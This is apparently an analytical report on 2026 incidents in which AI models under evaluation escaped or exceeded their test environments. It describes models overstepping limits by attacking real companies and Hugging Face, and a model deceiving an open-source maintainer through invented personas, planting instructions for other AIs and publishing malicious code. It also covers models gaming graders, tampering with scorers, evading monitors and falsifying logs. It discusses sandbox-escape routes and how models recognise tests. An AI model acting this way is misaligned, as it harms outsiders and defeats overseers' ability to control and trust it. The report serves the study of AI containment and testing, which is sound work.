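Meta's case had the same origin as Anthropic's. Reuters (2026) reported in early August that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during a test after an error by Irregular gave it internet access. The model was Muse Spark 1.1. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had also changed the hacked company's internal systems. Meta did not confirm this. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, Meta promised a full retrospective.

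On 4 August OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had also attacked a real website during an Irregular test, again because the fictional target had the same name as a real one. Irregular told reporters that Meta's incident arose from the same problem that Anthropic had described, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. An evaluator that serves several developers is therefore also a shared service, and one wrong setting at Irregular exposed outsiders to three companies' models.

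The Moonshot case did much less harm, and people disagree about what to call it. Frontier Security, an American testing company, was examining Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had already released for anyone to download. The test ran on Inspect, free evaluation software from UK AISI. Kimi K3 found that it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Without breaking into anything, it downloaded the test's public repository and searched it for the answers.

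The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) presented this as an escape. ComplexDiscovery concluded that it "was not an escape", citing a clarification that Frontier issued on 8 August. The sandbox had blocked most of the web, and Frontier had permitted GitHub so that the environment could fetch packages. Responsibility is in dispute as well. Frontier's chief executive spoke of "a leak in the sandbox", as Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, reports. A spokesperson for UK AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users of Inspect must configure it themselves. (UK AISI had just disclosed an incident of its own, in a test where it had switched on internet access deliberately.)

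ComplexDiscovery has the stronger argument about the word "escape". An escape requires a barrier, and Kimi K3 used a connection that its testers had allowed. By the same standard, the Claude models did not escape either, and they did far more damage, so whether a model escaped is a poor guide to how serious an incident is. ComplexDiscovery goes too far when it adds that containment was not the problem. Frontier had not meant to give the model any internet access, and the model had some, so isolation had failed. The connection was there to let packages in, so the cause was again a concession to convenience.

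### Causes and delays

The two main cases differ in almost every respect that matters for preventing another.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Agents broke out through a shared service | Nobody had closed the internet connection |
| First to notice | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Time until the developer noticed | Eight days from the start of the intrusion, nine to link it to Hugging Face | About three months for the earliest of the first three incidents, at least six for the January one |

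Someone could have found the fault in Anthropic's isolation in minutes by trying to open a website from inside the test machine. Finding OpenAI's would have taken much more work, because the agents used flaws in the package service that its maker did not know about. But OpenAI had a warning, since agents had already reached the internet through the same service in May.

The simpler failure also went undetected for longer. OpenAI's agents were numerous and noisy, crashed a server, and attacked a company with a capable security team. The Claude models worked one at a time against organisations they could enter through weak passwords and other basic security flaws. Such organisations are unlikely to watch closely for intruders, so developers can't rely on victims to tell them that a test has gone wrong. Anthropic pointed out in July that it had found its incidents through its own review, whereas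 OpenAI's victim had detected the attack. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but the review would not have started when it did without OpenAI's disclosure, and some of the runs were months old by then.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long the developers took to detect this behaviour, and that they should have been watching the tests in real time. Her criticism fits Anthropic's case well, but it applies mainly to July in OpenAI's case, because the responders already had the essential facts by 27 June.

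### Operational failure or misalignment

Anthropic first judged that faults in the harness and in operations explained its incidents better than a failure of alignment did. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend.) On this view, the models accepted their instructions as true and did the job they had been given. Anthropic has since withdrawn this reading and now thinks the models showed two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and the other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish a task.

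The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic took the responses the model had received from other computers during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but something about being in the middle of the task kept it from doing so.

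Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, correcting that belief should have changed its behaviour. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

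Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in these replays, which is that they begin partway through a run, so the model may simply be continuing what it had already started. A further experiment suggests that this happens. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope just before the model's next action, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. When three turns had passed since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. Pressing on is also a fault in an agent that works for hours without supervision, but it is a different fault from not caring about harm.

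OpenAI acknowledged at the start of its technical report that its models had misbehaved, but it called the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events. According to OpenAI, some of the tasks were impossible, the models were very persistent, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. The figures support the claim that some tasks were impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

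The word "outlier" is harder to accept. The board began in ordinary training work on spreadsheets and protein data, two months before the intrusion. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks there either, and it concedes that it trains at too large a scale to guarantee that every task is solvable. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing their surroundings, and that such probing became more common over part of the research model's training. All of this could easily happen again. METR and Redwood Research, which studied the agents' records, also took a less flattering view of the motive. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

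Each incident required both an open route and a model that would take it, so the operational and misalignment readings are compatible. The operational reading explains more in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and nothing in the record contradicts this. The operational failure was therefore decisive for the harm in that case, even though the misalignment was real. OpenAI, by contrast, had closed its network to the agents, though badly, and the agents opened it.

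Behaviour also depends on the model. Anthropic ran several models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the program running the simulation was meant to provoke bad behaviour, and because a model that dismissed the situation as a simulation was right. The differences between the models are more informative, since all faced the same kind of test. Instructions also make a large difference. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product.

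A developer who reads the incident as only an operational failure will fix the network and carry on, a comfortable conclusion because a network is much easier to fix than a model. OpenAI tried something close to this on 5 and 6 July, and the repair held for about a day after the evaluations resumed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that outside researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

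Teams also cannot yet rely on the models to behave better. In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism. When Anthropic later replayed that run, the model continued attacking the real company in most of the replays.

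## Realism against isolation

In July 2026 UK AISI ran a hacking test with internet access deliberately switched on, and an agent used the connection to try to deceive strangers. The institute left the connection open because a sealed test may be too unrealistic for anyone to learn much about the world from it. A team that can rely on neither its network nor its models might instead isolate every test and accept the inconvenience.

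### The argument for an open test

The argument has three steps and a conclusion:

1. Some failures happen only with real tools, real people and real stakes.
2. Isolation removes these.
3. An isolated test will therefore miss some failures.
4. So researchers must run some tests in the open.

The claim about tools is easy to support, because an imitation contains only what its builder thought to include. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in a package service that even its maker did not know about, and a team building a mock service would be unlikely to include those flaws. But the test did not require a live service, because the team could have run the real software inside a sealed network and found the same flaws there.

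Real people and real stakes matter mainly for tests of oversight. Unlike a real clerk, the colleague who plays the finance office in the mock company knows that no money will move and that nobody will lose a job over a late payment. An agent encounters the stakes only as text, and an £18,000 invoice reads the same whether or not the debt is real, so a good imitation should put the agent under much the same pressure. The case for real people and stakes is therefore strong for tests of reviewers but much weaker for tests of agents, and all the tests that went wrong in 2026 were tests of agents.

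Isolation also removes less realism than the argument implies. A team can copy working software into a sealed network and have experienced finance clerks use it there. It can't bring in services that other companies are running live, or people who don't know that a test is under way.

The best evidence that closed tests miss failures is Anthropic's admission that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its hacking incidents revealed. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), success in a test proves that a model has at least that much ability, and testers can predict its results on further tasks drawn from the same set. It is unclear how far the results carry over to a different setting. The live internet is a different setting from a sealed copy of part of it, so tests on the copy may miss failures that would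 occur on the internet.

Still, Anthropic's audits may have failed because nobody had thought of the right scenario, rather than because they were cut off from the internet. Anthropic's remedy fits that explanation. It added a hacking exercise with a deliberate mistake in its set-up and no solution within the permitted scope, the same situation that had led its models to misbehave in real life. Once a team knows to test that scenario, it can build it without an internet connection.

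Even if closed tests miss failures, the conclusion needs two more assumptions. The first is that researchers have no safer way to find those failures. This is at least partly false, because they can study ordinary use, in which a model already meets real people and has its safeguards on. Most of the public cases in METR's catalogue of misbehaving agents probably came from such use. But studying ordinary use tells researchers little about a model with its safeguards off, which is what capability tests are for. The second assumption is that the knowledge is worth the risk, a judgement researchers would be making about a risk that falls on outsiders.

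### What closed simulations have found

A model in a closed simulation can't reach anyone, so a team can study a model that it would not risk connecting to outside systems. Anthropic did this in August 2026 with a model it had deliberately made worse. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results. If a task has a loophole, the model may collect the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic suspected that reward hacking had contributed to its incidents, and wanted to see what a large amount of it would do to a model.

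Its researchers took a model of the same class as Claude Opus and trained it on 80 of the company's own training environments, all with known loopholes. Models had exploited some of these loopholes during real training runs, and reviewers had found the others during quality checks. The researchers then tested the trained model in a range of scenarios, some of which drew on the OpenAI and UK AISI incidents. A second AI model imitated every tool, writing a plausible reply to each command the tested model issued, so no computer carried out the commands.

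The retrained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to the developer and other companies. It tampered with the program that scored it and repeatedly tried to evade monitoring so that it could cheat. It also gave advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. In one scenario, the researchers told it that it had real internet access and that everything outside the exercise was out of scope. It described an outside system as real and then attacked it. It behaved well when it could see no grader to please, so an ordinary audit might easily have passed it.

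The comparison models make these results useful. Before the extra training, the same model made no unauthorised attacks in the hacking simulations, and several publicly available Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree. A second model simulated the computer, surely unconvincingly in places, but this was equally true for every model compared. The extra training is therefore the most likely explanation for the change.

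The result is harder to apply to a normal model because all 80 environments were defective. When Anthropic froze its production environments for about a month in April, it flagged a little over 10% of them, and for a wider range of faults. The experiment established that a large amount of reward hacking can produce this behaviour, but not what a small amount does, and Anthropic does not think that cheating in training was the only cause of its incidents. The attacks are also poor evidence of skill, because the imitating model decides whether a break-in works and may allow an attempt that a real server would refuse.

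The public models' good behaviour also depends on the choice of scenario, since Claude Opus 5 often did serious harm in Anthropic's later simulation of the Mythos 5 break-in.

UK AISI simulated research inside an AI company to look for sabotage by models that nobody had trained to misbehave. It varied the 297 scenarios by the purpose and method of the research, and by whether the research threatened the continued operation of the model under test. Each model carried out a whole task without human help. AI graders then searched the records for sabotage. They reported a few cases of unprompted sabotage, but people checked these and found that the graders were mistaken.

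That clean result is more informative than it looks because Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help with the safety research, so the scenarios did test whether they would sabotage it. In earlier rounds, models had often refused to help at all, which left them no opportunity for sabotage.

In one part of the study, models inherited sabotage that was already under way. To create these cases, the evaluators had a separate model write complete sabotage attempts, then cut them off at various points. UK AISI concedes that a model may never meet such a history in practice, although it could when one agent takes over another's work. Waiting for this to happen in a real laboratory might take a long time and would mean hoping for an accident. In a simulation, the evaluators could produce the situation at will and measure how often each model continued the sabotage. But they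 could not learn whether a colleague would have caught it, because the simulation didn't include any.

Closed simulation is thus good for comparing models and tracing causes. It gives only a rough idea of how often something will happen in the real world, and almost no idea of how people there will respond.

### UK AISI's open test

UK AISI's incident began with a routine comparison between a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, and one the institute already had. It tested seven models on the two ranges, with 122 runs in total. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break through that barrier. The evaluators had switched off the developers' classifiers for hacking and given the agents open internet access.

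In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to solve its exercise through a real open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. It proposed a change containing malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then invented several people and used them to press a maintainer for approval. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change.

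The agent also sent messages and files to strangers to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. It planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found the notes and reused its accounts. OpenAI's agents had built a similar message board, but inside the company.

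Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) and one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs, but this is weak evidence about any one of them. If the runs were split equally, each model had about nine, and a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still complete nine independent runs without incident about one time in eight. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents had found the notes.

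On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. The institute stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines. The institute responded much faster than OpenAI did to its own warnings, but the agents had been active since 25 July. The alert came from general security software that was not designed to monitor the evaluation.

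The institute notified GitHub, helped remove what the agent had left there, and contacted other people affected. It published its account on 4 August and planned an independent review by METR.

UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it says that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. The institute says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. The model deserves no credit for this outcome, and Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considers its conduct severe. "No harm" is also a generous description for the maintainer, since an agent used invented people to manipulate someone who had never agreed to take part.

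The institute lists several causes. The agent was persistent, the task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. That mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to use the open internet only for permitted purposes, or to avoid deceiving people. Earlier evaluators had seen no clear need for such instructions with alignment-trained models. UK AISI had judged the risk of an open connection acceptable, and concedes that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

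The judgement looks doubtful even for weaker models, because neither of the institute's reasons for the open connection required so much access. The agents had to download tools, but access to a short list of sites would have been enough for that. The institute also reasoned that a human attacker would have the internet, so a fair test of ability should provide it too. But in an exercise set inside a simulated network, an attacker benefits from looking things up, which does not require an account that can write to strangers. The access that did the damage therefore added very little realism to the test.

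The open test did uncover something important. UK AISI says it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and calls this "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". That is true, and the finding is the best case for open testing that 2026 produced. But the institute was comparing two cyber ranges at the time and had not set out to study deception. It also calls the evaluation "controlled", which is hard to accept for the days when nobody was watching it.

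A failure may first turn up in an open test, but researchers can study it afterwards in a closed one. The Mythos 5 agent had tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people will install. The institute then looked for such attacks in simulations. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to UK AISI's list of its publications.

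UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the first phase of repairs was complete and that most evaluation work could resume. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, had helped. The institute had made the three changes it promised in August:

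- It tightened its controls on internet access. Its plan in August was to require a positive justification for any access, which until then had been the default in its hacking tests.
- It introduced monitoring of evaluations while they run. It had wanted monitors that could flag or block an action outside the scope as it happened.
- It reassessed the design of its evaluations and environments, having undertaken to assume that a capable model may exceed its remit and to check that the intended route can solve each task.

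These changes address the causes the institute had identified, except the models' behaviour, which it can't fix. Later that month, UK AISI (2026) wrote that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. In July, its environment had protected the institute's own systems in this way, but not the public.

### Models that notice the test

The main objection to closed tests is that a model may recognise one and behave better during it. The Claude models in the sabotage study could recognise tests when asked. Clues that reveal a test are hard to remove. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and took steps to hide where the agent was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and assembled a timeline of some of the institute's research.

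The problem affects decisions about release. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains. If newer models are also better at spotting evaluations, the scores could improve without the models becoming safer. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested in replications of the July incident, but they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. More tests of the same sort can't show which explanation is right, since both predict good behaviour in any test the model recognises.

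In September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

When a model can recognise tests, its measured rate of rule-breaking may be too low or too high. Suppose that a model breaks the rules in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten. Its measured rate will then be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%, barely more than a quarter of the true rate. If the model instead treats tests as games in which nothing counts, and breaks the rules in 20% of the tasks it takes to be tests, the measured rate will be 18.5%, almost four times the true rate. To correct either figure, the evaluators would have to know how the model behaves when it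 thinks the situation is real, which is what the test is meant to measure.

An agent tested in the real world may not realize that it is real. In the July incident, Mythos 5 was on the real internet, dealing with real people, and UK AISI still could not establish when, or how far, the agent understood this. A model that has been through thousands of simulations may mistake the real world for another simulation. An open test would then put outsiders at risk without giving the evaluators the realism they wanted.

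The institute then tried to settle the matter with closed tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and studied what the model did and how it reasoned. Mythos 5 often concluded that its human targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

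Anthropic's replays of the same model's earlier break-in also suggest that believing a situation was real made little difference to what the model did. This is worrying behavior, but it is fairly encouraging for closed testing, because a model that attacks whether or not it believes the situation is real will also attack in a simulation. It would be rash to assume that newer models share this indifference, given the dispute over why they behave better.

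Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had used this excuse in July, when it was false. If a model makes the excuse whether or not it is true, neither the model nor its developer can rely on it. The bad behaviour therefore matters even when the model is right about the simulation, though a developer might object that attacking an imaginary company is no worse than winning a computer game. Good behaviour in a recognisable test deserves less weight than bad behaviour, since a model that meant to misbehave later would also have reason to behave well in the test.

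### When a test overstates the danger

How often a model behaves badly in a test can still be a poor guide to how often customers will see that behaviour. OpenAI found that the set-up of its public product could cut attacks during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. With that reduction, a model that attacked in one run out of ten in testing might attack in fewer than one out of a thousand.

In this comparison, the exercise stayed the same but the set-up around the model changed. The realism argument covers tools, people and stakes but not that set-up. Customers may learn more from a sealed test that uses the product's own instructions than from an open test of a bare model, and the sealed test puts nobody at risk. UK AISI's evaluation was realistic about the internet but not about the model, since the public could not obtain Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in the configurations it tested.

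The original result is still a valid warning despite the hundredfold reduction. The reduction applies to people who use the product as sold, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not running that way. A developer's staff and training programs may run a model with fewer instructions or none, and anyone who stole the model could remove them all. A small rate also adds up over enough tasks, as the risk of escape does over enough runs, although few ordinary tasks put a model under as much pressure as ExploitGym does.

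A developer therefore has good reason to measure both set-ups and publish the two rates together. The bare model's rate shows how much the safeguards and instructions need to prevent, and the product's rate shows how well they prevent it. Publishing a single figure without describing the set-up could mislead a reader by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

### Between closed and open

A team can use a setup between a fully imitated world and the open internet, in which only the parts that its research question depends on are real.

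To test whether an agent will deceive people, the team can have another model play those people. In the mock company, a simulated supplier can send increasingly angry emails all night at little cost, and nobody is harmed if the agent lies to it. But the team can't learn whether the lie would have worked on a real person. A suspicious maintainer stopped the worst attempt in July, whereas a simulated maintainer is only as suspicious as the team's instructions make it. The agent may also recognise the way simulated people write, which again raises the problem of the agent knowing it is being tested.

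Consenting participants are better for testing the overseers. A clerk who has agreed to take part can be as tired and distracted as any other, and the team can restore some of the stakes by tying pay to results. The main loss is surprise, since people who know that a test is coming look harder, and the study will probably overstate how well they perform. The team can reduce this effect by spreading the test over months of ordinary work, but that makes the study slower, more expensive and closer to a test on a real institution.

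When a test measures research or hacking skill, the agent mostly needs to read, so the team can give it a recorded copy of part of the web. The copy can contain real manuals, forums and software, with all their errors. But forms don't work, missing pages can't be fetched, and the news stops on the day of the recording, so the agent may realize it is in a test. It also can't ask a question on a forum or try a service to see how it reacts, as a skilled attacker might, so the test may understate what the model could achieve.

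OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes a larger effort to build "an offline world" for training and evaluating its most advanced models. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet.

Limiting the agent to a short list of permitted sites preserves more realism, because the services on those sites are live and up to date. But the agent can't reach anything else, and repeated refused connections are another clue that it is in a test. The bigger problem is that a site can be both useful and dangerous. GitHub is an obvious site to permit because it hosts programmers' tools, but Kimi K3 found the answers to its test there, and Mythos 5 used it to reach the maintainer. The list therefore has to specify permitted actions as well as sites,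 so that an agent may download a tool but not open an account or post a message. This restriction would have barely affected UK AISI's hacking test.

Some questions will still need an agent that can act over a live connection, such as how a model behaves when a service responds in ways no one has recorded. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to run hacking tests offline by default, with a connection only to the model itself. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must first determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. UK AISI could not have met that condition in July, when its agents worked for up to three days before anyone noticed.

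## How containment is verified

A team that says nothing can get out of its test environment is making a claim about every path out, including paths nobody has thought of. Testing the known paths can disprove this claim but cannot prove it. In the mock company, the team can confirm that three paths are closed: the payment tool holds no bank login, the firewall blocks outside addresses, and the mailbox delivers only to made-up suppliers. If the server also has a maintenance connection that bypasses the firewall, and nobody on the team knows about it, the team will not test that fourth path.

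A sandbox often contains more than its builders realise. OpenClaw, for example, identified UK AISI from names left in network settings and security certificates, and mapped part of the institute's cloud set-up. The institute had at first blocked all outside network access except internal relays to language models. This was not an escape, because nothing got out, but a team that doesn't know everything in its sandbox is unlikely to know every way out of it.

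A team can show only that a particular agent, given a certain amount of time in a certain configuration, did not get out by any route the team could detect.

### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest way to check containment is to inspect the configuration. A reviewer reads the settings, tries to open a website from inside the test machine, and looks for logins that should not be there. Software can do some of this. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, a tool that tests an evaluation framework for leaked data, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access while the framework runs untrusted code.

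Inspection is good at finding mistakes, such as the one that made Anthropic's incidents possible. It can't find an unknown flaw in correctly configured software, and OpenAI's agents escaped through such a flaw. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) goes a little further by comparing properties of the sandbox software itself, such as its history of known flaws and how quickly its makers fix them. These properties help bound how many flaws there are and how easily an agent could reach them, but they don't reveal a particular flaw.

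Careful teams also miss simple mistakes. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a simulated company network that OpenAI's newest models broke into. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, as Constantin reports, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. A set-up error still gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The error was in the exercise, not the barrier around it, so it made the test easier rather than more dangerous. But a design review can't catch mistakes that people make later, while building, and a similar error in a firewall would have been far more serious.

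Trying to break the sandbox can reveal escape paths that nobody listed. OpenAI had its strongest models try to escape from hardened virtual machines and learned that they could. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, since the attacker may have been too weak, too hurried or unwilling. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' success at escaping rose roughly with the logarithm of their computing budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Many of the attempts cost only about a dollar. A sandbox that survives a short attack may therefore not survive the much longer evaluation that follows.

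Of the ways to verify containment, only monitoring during the run can also stop harm already under way. In August Anthropic introduced a program that looks for a model aggressively probing its environment or unexpectedly getting online. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Training runs need a modified version, because a model that loses reward whenever the monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor instead of the behaviour. A lack of alerts doesn't prove containment either, since the monitor may have missed something. A team can reduce this doubt by staging harmless violations and counting how many the monitor detects.

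Reviewing records afterwards comes too late for anyone the agent has already harmed, but it lets reviewers search for things that nobody knew to watch for at the time. They can find these only if they read the records that contain them. Before the July incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. If that sample had been a random 10%, it would have had about a 53% chance (0.9^6) of missing all six of the affected runs that Anthropic reported in July.

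The records also have to be kept where the agent can't change or delete them. OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes tried to erase or falsify their outputs and message logs to mislead the automatic scorer. None of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. Even an accurate transcript shows only what the agent saw and did, so a reviewer also needs the network logs to tell whether the agent connected to a real bank or an imitation. UK AISI has released a free tool, Transect, that helps reviewers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

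The two main failures of 2026 would have looked quite different to each kind of check.

| Evidence | Anthropic's open connection | OpenAI's flawed package service |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the configuration | Could have found it in minutes | Would have missed flaws unknown to the maker |
| Attempt to break the sandbox | Would very probably have found it | Would probably have found a way out, since agents in ordinary training did |
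| Monitoring during the run | Could have found it sooner | Raised an alarm in June, but staff let the run continue |
| Review of records | Found it up to six months late | Established what had happened after the damage |

### Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators

In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that combine these kinds of evidence. Anthropic follows them too. The practices do not apply to customers who use its released models with the safeguards on.

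By default, every hacking test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only permitted outside connection is to the model, which runs elsewhere. The keys that authorise this connection stay outside the sandbox so the agent can't take them and use them for something else.

The evaluator must verify this configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic's experience supports such frequent checks. When it searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox software. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. If a developer's own staff make such errors, an outside partner probably will too.

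Next, the evaluator has the model attack the sandbox. The model checks the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds, and people supervise it closely. The attempt takes place without an internet connection and "ideally" inside a second sandbox. Because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic would also like partners to test this way at length beforehand. It is odd that the second sandbox is only an ideal, since this is the only step in which the evaluator asks the model to escape. Without it, the evaluator depends partly on the model stopping when told to, and the incidents of 2026 gave good reason to doubt that it will.

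The evaluator also confirms that the task can be solved, because agents that can't complete a task often look for a way round it. Marchand and colleagues did this for their test by writing a working solution to every task and having a model carry it out. This is straightforward when the builders have planted the weakness themselves, but Zero Energy contained no planted weakness, so its builders had no ready-made solution to run. Solvability is therefore most difficult to confirm for the hardest tests of hacking ability.

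Every prompt must state the scope of the exercise, including the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open, which would make the claim false. However, instructions can lose their effect over time. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 break-in, the effect of reminders about scope faded within a few turns, so one statement at the start of an hours-long run is probably not enough.

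A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout the test. It may be another model or a set of fixed rules, but it must be given the test's scope, since the same download may be allowed in one test and forbidden in another. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the test.

The evaluator does all this checking itself, so if it skips a step, others may not know unless an outside body can inspect it.

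### OpenAI's plan and the Australian guidance

OpenAI's plan of action, published in August with its technical report, is mainly about rebuilding its own research systems. Technical controls now bar high-risk work from reaching the internet directly or through another service, though some of it may use cached web content. Untrusted code must run inside virtual machines. Two separate layers restrict its network access, one at the sandbox and another across the group of machines. Neither the agents nor a compromised service should be able to change those restrictions.

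Under the plan, verification is ongoing. OpenAI argues that it is "not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once", because several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. It is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly, and eventually all the time. Anthropic checks for the same problem less often, before each evaluation. The difference hardly matters for a test that takes an afternoon, but OpenAI's agents kept control of the package service for more than a week in June and July, and a check made before the run would have been out of date by the second day.

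OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys meant to reveal an intruder. An honest run has no reason to touch a decoy, so an alarm from one is unlikely to be false. Monitors that read the models' reasoning are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would have changed the outcome on 27 June, when the responders knew the alarm was real but let the run continue. The two periods can still add up to an hour, which would have been quick enough to limit the Hugging Face intrusion, which took days, but possibly too slow for the harmful code that Mythos 5 published, which was online for only about an hour.

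OpenAI says its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and knew what to look for. Such an alert could also have come after 8 July, when the agents were already online.

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, is for any organisation that tests AI models or agents for hacking ability or for use in cyber defence. Its main readers are the senior leaders who authorise such tests and answer for the risks. It focuses on tests where agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and on tests with reduced or disabled safeguards. It does not cover the security of production environments where agents do ordinary work.

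The guidance uses "harness" more broadly than most developers do, to cover all the controls, tools, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure that an organisation uses to manage, constrain, observe and evaluate an agent. This is useful because it makes human procedures part of what a team has to get right. On 27 June, the workflow around OpenAI's monitoring tool failed even though the tool itself worked.

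There are four key actions:

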